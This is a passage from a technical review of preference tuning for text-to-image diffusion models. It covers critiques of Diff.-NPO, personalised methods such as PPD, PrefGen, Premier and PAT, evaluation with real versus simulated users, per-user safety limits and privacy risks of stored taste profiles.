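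These results support using a blend of the original and previous models as the reference, but they don't show that the blend works because of the game. Linear-DPO also improved on a fixed reference by slowly updating the reference toward the tuned model, and its derivation involves no game.

### Do the experiments contain cyclic preferences?

Hu and colleagues motivate the method with circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, but their training data contains none. Averaging the five ranks gives each image a single number, and ordering images by a single number can't produce a cycle. Training also uses only one comparison from each group of eight images, whereas a cycle needs at least three. The paper's introduction says the models train on Pick-a-Pic's human preferences, but the experiments use only its prompts.

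The labels also leave out how close each choice is. If three of five scores are higher for one image and two are higher for another, the first image's true win rate across the scores is 60%, but Diff.-NPO averages the ranks and labels one image the winner with certainty. Hu and colleagues say this is why a squared-error loss from earlier work on Nash learning did worse in their tests, since that loss assumes winners are drawn at random according to the true preference probabilities. However, the equilibrium also depends on those probabilities.

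The labels cause most of the problem. If people labeled random pairs of images from the previous model and ρ were 0, an equilibrium mixture would be a stationary point of the loss. Each image in the mixture would win half of its comparisons, so training on the labels would not change the model.

Pick-a-Pic's labels would not be a good test of whether a person's preferences are circular, because rejected images did not appear again. A user who preferred A to B and then C to A would never compare B with C, so those choices couldn't reveal a cycle even if the user's preferences contained one.

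Researchers could look for cycles in the data that Diff.-NPO already generates. Eight images contain 56 groups of three. For each group, they could compare every pair by a majority of the five scores and count how often the results form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the scores ranked three images independently and at random, about 7% of groups would form a cycle. A much lower rate would suggest that cycles matter little for these scores, though the rate could still be different for human votes.

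A more direct test would create cycles by simulating three groups of users with the rankings in the earlier example. Online DPO and Diff.-NPO would then train on votes sampled at random from them. *Towards General Preference Alignment* and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) both describe a suitable measure, the duality gap, which is zero only when no rival can gain an advantage. The gap would test the game-theoretic claim more directly than win rates over the original model do.

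## Learning what individual users prefer

When two users give opposite labels to the same pair of images, the labels conflict only if the model doesn't know who gave them. In the earlier example, half of the users liked vivid images and half liked muted ones. A model that knows which user it is serving can make the kind that user prefers.

Suppose one user from each group labels the same pair. Diffusion-DPO has only one margin for that pair, so the two labels push it in opposite directions. The average loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.69. If the margin can depend on the user, it can be 3 for the first user and −3 for the second, and the average loss falls to 0.05 without giving either label less weight.

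### Adding the user to Diffusion-DPO

Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, brought this idea to diffusion models with a method called PPD. It keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss but gives the tuned model an extra input u, a list of numbers describing the user. The tuned model's error on an image becomes

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c, u)‖²

The reference model does not receive u, so one frozen copy serves as the starting point for everyone.

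PPD shows a vision-language model four of a user's past choices and takes u, the vector that represents the user, from the model's internal activations. PPD can therefore serve people outside the training data, which would be impossible if u were only an identification number. New layers in the image generator combine u with the noisy image, and training changes only these layers.

Dang and colleagues first tested PPD on three simulated users, each of whom always chose the image that scored higher on one automatic metric. A single PPD model served all three users. For the user who followed the aesthetic score, PPD raised that score from 5.33 to 5.92, while a separate Diffusion-DPO model for that user reached 6.42. Across the three users, PPD achieved 54% to 77% of the improvement that separate models did.

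*Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* tested its method, PPD, with data from real Pick-a-Pic users. GPT-4o received four of a user's choices and predicted which of two new images that user would prefer. In the conference version, it chose PPD's image over the untuned model's 83% of the time for users in the training data and 78% for new users. (The preprint's abstract gives an average of 76%.) Some of this improvement probably comes from changes that nearly everyone would like, since the untuned model had no preference training.

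### Inferring taste from liked and disliked images

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PrefGen*, also use a multimodal model to infer taste, but they train it for the task first. Their method has four steps:

1. Show the multimodal model some images that a user liked and disliked, and train it to predict whether the user would like another one.
2. Take two lists of numbers from inside this model. One comes from the middle layers, which best distinguish users from one another, and the other from the top layers, which best separate liked from disliked images.
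3. Convert the second list into the form that SDXL's text encoder produces.
4. Feed both lists and an encoding of one liked image into new layers in SDXL, and train these with the ordinary denoising loss.

Learning individual preferences requires data from many users, so Mo and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulate 50,153 users, each with about fifty visual likes and dislikes. FLUX generated images from prompts that included some of these attributes, and the simulated users marked which images they liked.

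In another test, using choices from 38 real Pick-a-Pic users, PrefGen scored 76.8 on an estimate of whether the user would like an image, and the next best method scored 69.4. The estimate comes from the multimodal model trained in the first step, so it may favour PrefGen. PrefGen's lead was smaller on a separate measure of style similarity, at 57.1 against 54.5.

Much of the match in style seems to come from the single liked image. When Mo and colleagues replaced it with another user's, style similarity for the simulated users fell from 59.2 to 53.3. Replacing either list of inferred numbers lowered the similarity by less than one point. For someone who likes several styles, the result may therefore depend heavily on which liked image the system picks.

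### A vector for each user

*Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 1,000 training users a vector of 30,720 numbers instead of using the multimodal model. It learns these vectors while training new layers for FLUX. The layers combine the user's vector with each part of the prompt, so the same taste can affect a cat and its background differently. Training uses only the ordinary denoising loss on images the user liked, so it never has to make the model worse at denoising a losing image.

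With this loss alone, the layers learned a general taste and barely used the vectors. Wang and colleagues added a second loss that pushes different users' effects on the generator apart. Without it, the main measure of match to a user's taste fell from 0.69 to 0.45. This loss also pushes apart the effects of users who like the same things, so it can be too strong. Multiplying one of its two weights by ten lowered the match from 0.70 to 0.67 on a smaller set of test users.

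Premier describes a new user as a mixture of known ones:

e_new = a_1 · e_1 + a_2 · e_2 + … + a_1000 · e_1000

Here e_i is the vector of training user i. Training fits only the weights a_i, using eight images that the new user liked. Fitting 1,000 weights is easier than fitting all 30,720 numbers in a vector, and it worked better for users with fewer than eight images. Fitting the whole vector worked better for users with longer histories. The mixture also depends on having varied training users, and with only 100 of them, the match fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

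The table compares Premier with other methods on 50 new users. ViPer's scoring model computes the taste scores using 20 images that the user liked or disliked. LoRA adds a small set of trainable weights to a model, and here each user has a separate set.

| Method | Match to the user's taste | Match to the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX, not personalised | 0.395 | 0.309 |
| ViPer, which describes the user's taste in words | 0.516 | 0.298 |
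| InstantStyle, which copies the style of one image | 0.628 | 0.299 |
| Premier | 0.689 | 0.318 |
| Separate LoRA for each user | 0.710 | 0.301 |
| Images the user actually liked | 0.889 | 0.303 |

The separate LoRAs matched users' tastes slightly better than Premier did but followed prompts less closely. They also need 10.7 megabytes of storage per user, compared with Premier's 61 kilobytes. But Premier's shared layers take up another 1.8 gigabytes, so it saves space only with more than about 170 users.

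Premier's lead almost vanished on 20 users from another dataset, PIP, each of whom had more varied tastes. Premier scored 0.720, and Bagel, a general image model that copied the style of one liked image, scored 0.715.

### A personal reward at generation time

PAT, the method in *Personalize at Test Time*, leaves the image generator unchanged. It gives each user a reward model and, like ReNO, adjusts the starting noise to raise the reward.

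A vision-language model first marks which of about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles and moods, appear in 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images. A second network compresses the attributes into 50 dimensions, and an evaluator learns to score any image on each of them. If s(c, x) is the list of 50 scores for image x and prompt c, the reward for user u is

r_u(c, x) = (G + b_u) · s(c, x)

G is a list of weights shared by all users, and b_u is the user's deviation from it. PAT fits both using the Bradley–Terry model and penalizes b_u by γ times its squared size.

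The shared part, G, matters most when a user has made few choices. In an example with one dimension, vividness, the two images in each pair differ by one point. If G is 1, an average user picks the vivid image 73% of the time. A new user picks the muted image in two of their first three pairs. Someone who chooses the vivid image 65% of the time in the long run has a 24% chance of starting this way. The table shows the predicted chance that the new user picks the vivid image next, with γ = 0.5. The middle column leaves out G and applies the penalty to the user's whole weight.

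| Choices so far | Without the shared part | With the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
| 1 vivid, 2 muted | 43% | 57% |
| 10 vivid, 20 muted | 35% | 38% |

After three choices, 57% is much closer than 43% to the user's true rate of 65%. The shared part makes the early prediction worse for someone who really prefers muted images, but it has little effect after thirty choices.

PAT predicted about 77% of held-out choices by 631 Pick-a-Pic users, compared with about 70% for a single set of weights for everyone. Fitting G and b_u together improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for users with 21 to 30 training pairs, but not for those with 11 to 20, who should have benefited most. This is probably because the version without joint fitting already pulled each user's weights towards an average, so both versions shared information between users.

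With Stable Diffusion 3.5, PAT adjusts the noise 30 times for each image. In 63.0% of comparisons, GPT-5.5 judged that PAT's image suited the user better than an ordinary Stable Diffusion 3.5 image. PPD reached 58.5% in the same test, and adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt reached 55.7%. PAT's images did not score consistently higher on PickScore, HPS, CLIP or the aesthetic score, which suggests the improvement was specific to each user. But PAT needs at least 30 times as much computation per image, whereas Premier adds about one second.

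Other methods also describe users by what they have in common. In *PIPE*, Ryu, Hsu and colleagues represent each user as a weighted mix of a few basic types and train with Diffusion-DPO. They report a win rate of 63.2% over PPD. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes Collaborative DPO, an image-editing method that links users with similar tastes in a network so that each can benefit from the others' choices.

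### Would the users themselves agree?

In the main tests of these methods, someone or something else judged what the user would like.

| Method | Users in the test | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD | 469 from Pick-a-Pic | GPT-4o | Preferred to the untuned model 81% of the time |
| PrefGen | Histories given to the judges | 15 design experts | Preferred to each rival more than 63% of the time |
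| Premier | 50 from PrefGen's data collection | ViPer's scoring model | Scored above FLUX 88% of the time |
| PAT | 631 from Pick-a-Pic | GPT-5.5 | Preferred to the untuned model 63% of the time |

A judge who sees a few of a user's favourite images can recognise an obvious style, such as watercolour. The judge may then choose an image that repeats that style, even if the user would have found it too similar to those favourites. Simulated users' tastes are even easier to infer because they start out as lists of visual attributes, while real people may like an image for reasons they can't describe.

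Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalised language models on the people whose preferences had trained them. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated answers for an earlier study two years before. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. Two were trained with DPO on the earlier ratings, one of them with a learned vector for each user. Both beat a generic model and a model with a description of the user in its prompt, but the personalised DPO model was only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

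One reason may be that prompts already reveal a lot about the people who write them. Kirk and colleagues point out that training on pooled data can teach a model what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. The same could happen with images, if people who ask for anime portraits mostly prefer bright colours. Tastes may also have changed over the two years.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the right order, but they predicted individual judgments poorly and varied much less than the real participants. Simulations may therefore be enough to show which method is better on average, but they are weak evidence that a method suits a particular person.

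*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) collected about 70,000 image ratings from some 200 real people, with 15 people rating each image. For people outside the training data, its personalised model correctly predicted which of two images a person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which uses no information about the user. The two models predicted average ratings almost equally well, so most of this small advantage seems to come from personalisation.

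Maerten and colleagues also used their model to rewrite prompts for particular users. In a user study, people preferred images optimised for them to images optimised for someone else. This comparison is better than one with an untuned model, because both images were optimised in the same way and differ only in whose taste they were optimised for.

### When users disagree about what is acceptable

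Users also differ in how much violence, nudity and other sensitive content they will accept. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, handle these differences much as PPD handles differences in taste. They created 1,000 simulated users, each with an age, gender, religion and state of health, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer which kinds of content each user would accept.

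One method generates two images for each sensitive subject, one from an unsafe prompt and one from a safer version of that prompt. If a user rejects that kind of content, the safer image is labeled as preferred. If the user accepts it, the unsafe image is labeled as preferred when the prompt asks for such content. The model is trained with the Diffusion-DPO loss and takes a description of the user as an extra input.

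With SDXL, the method's outputs respected a new user's limits 65% of the time, according to GPT-4.1-mini. The best alternative, which rewrote prompts for a model with general safety training, reached 54%. About a third of the method's outputs still failed, so it could not be a parent's only protection for a child.

The model adapted less to individual users on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than on SDXL. On the researchers' own test prompts, detectors flagged 51% of the images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, 26% with the most permissive of five test profiles and 20% with the strictest, so most of the reduction occurred regardless of the profile. On SDXL, they flagged 58% for the original model, 39% with the most permissive profile and 10% with the strictest.

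A single filter can be too strict for some people and too loose for others, which is the argument for individual limits. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a medical teacher needs accurate anatomical pictures that a general filter might block as explicit, while a parent may want stricter protection than the filter provides. If an image affects only the adult who asked for it, that person's tolerance is a reasonable guide.

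The argument for common limits is that many images affect people other than the user. A humiliating picture of a classmate may be acceptable to the user but not to the classmate. Lei and colleagues exclude illegal content, copyright infringement and political content from the personal settings because they think these need the same limits for everyone. But they let users' preferences decide about hate, harassment, propaganda and self-harm. Those preferences are a poor measure of safety, because much of the harm from the first three falls on other people, and a person at risk of self-harm might be the one who asks for looser limits.

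A sensible arrangement is to let users add restrictions freely but loosen them only within limits that apply to everyone. Lei and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with a fixed minimum set of restrictions that blocks content such as child sexual abuse material. The model does not learn this minimum from their training pairs, so a separate safeguard has to enforce it.

They also recommend asking users for their limits instead of guessing from their age or religion, which could lead to stereotyping. Their results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 support this. The outputs respected users' limits 38% of the time when the model received only personal characteristics, 51% when it received only a list of accepted and rejected content, and 64% when it received both. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study also wanted to state their preferences rather than have a system infer them.

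### Sparse histories, privacy and shared images

Many people make too few choices for a system to learn their taste. Dang and colleagues left out 824 of roughly 4,800 Pick-a-Pic users because they had fewer than four usable examples. The PAT experiment used the 631 users with the most data, who each had more than 60 pairs, so its 77% accuracy may not hold for occasional users. Taste can also depend on the subject. Someone may like muted colors in landscapes and vivid ones in cartoons, but PPD picks its four examples at random, regardless of the new prompt.

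A record of someone's taste can also identify them. A classifier given PPD's description of a user, based on only four choices, could narrow 300 people down to 16 candidates, who included the right person 90% of the time. Picking 16 people at random would include the right person about 5% of the time. Removing names is therefore not enough to make stored preferences anonymous. Safety profiles are even more sensitive if they include religion or mental health.

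Images that many people will see, such as posters, still need a compromise, but knowing each person's taste lets the developer choose that compromise explicitly. Suppose one viewer gives a vivid image a score of 2 and another gives it 0, while both give a middling image 0.8. The vivid image has the higher total, but the middling image is better for the less satisfied viewer. If the two viewers' scores are on comparable scales, the developer can decide whether to prioritize the total or the less satisfied viewer.
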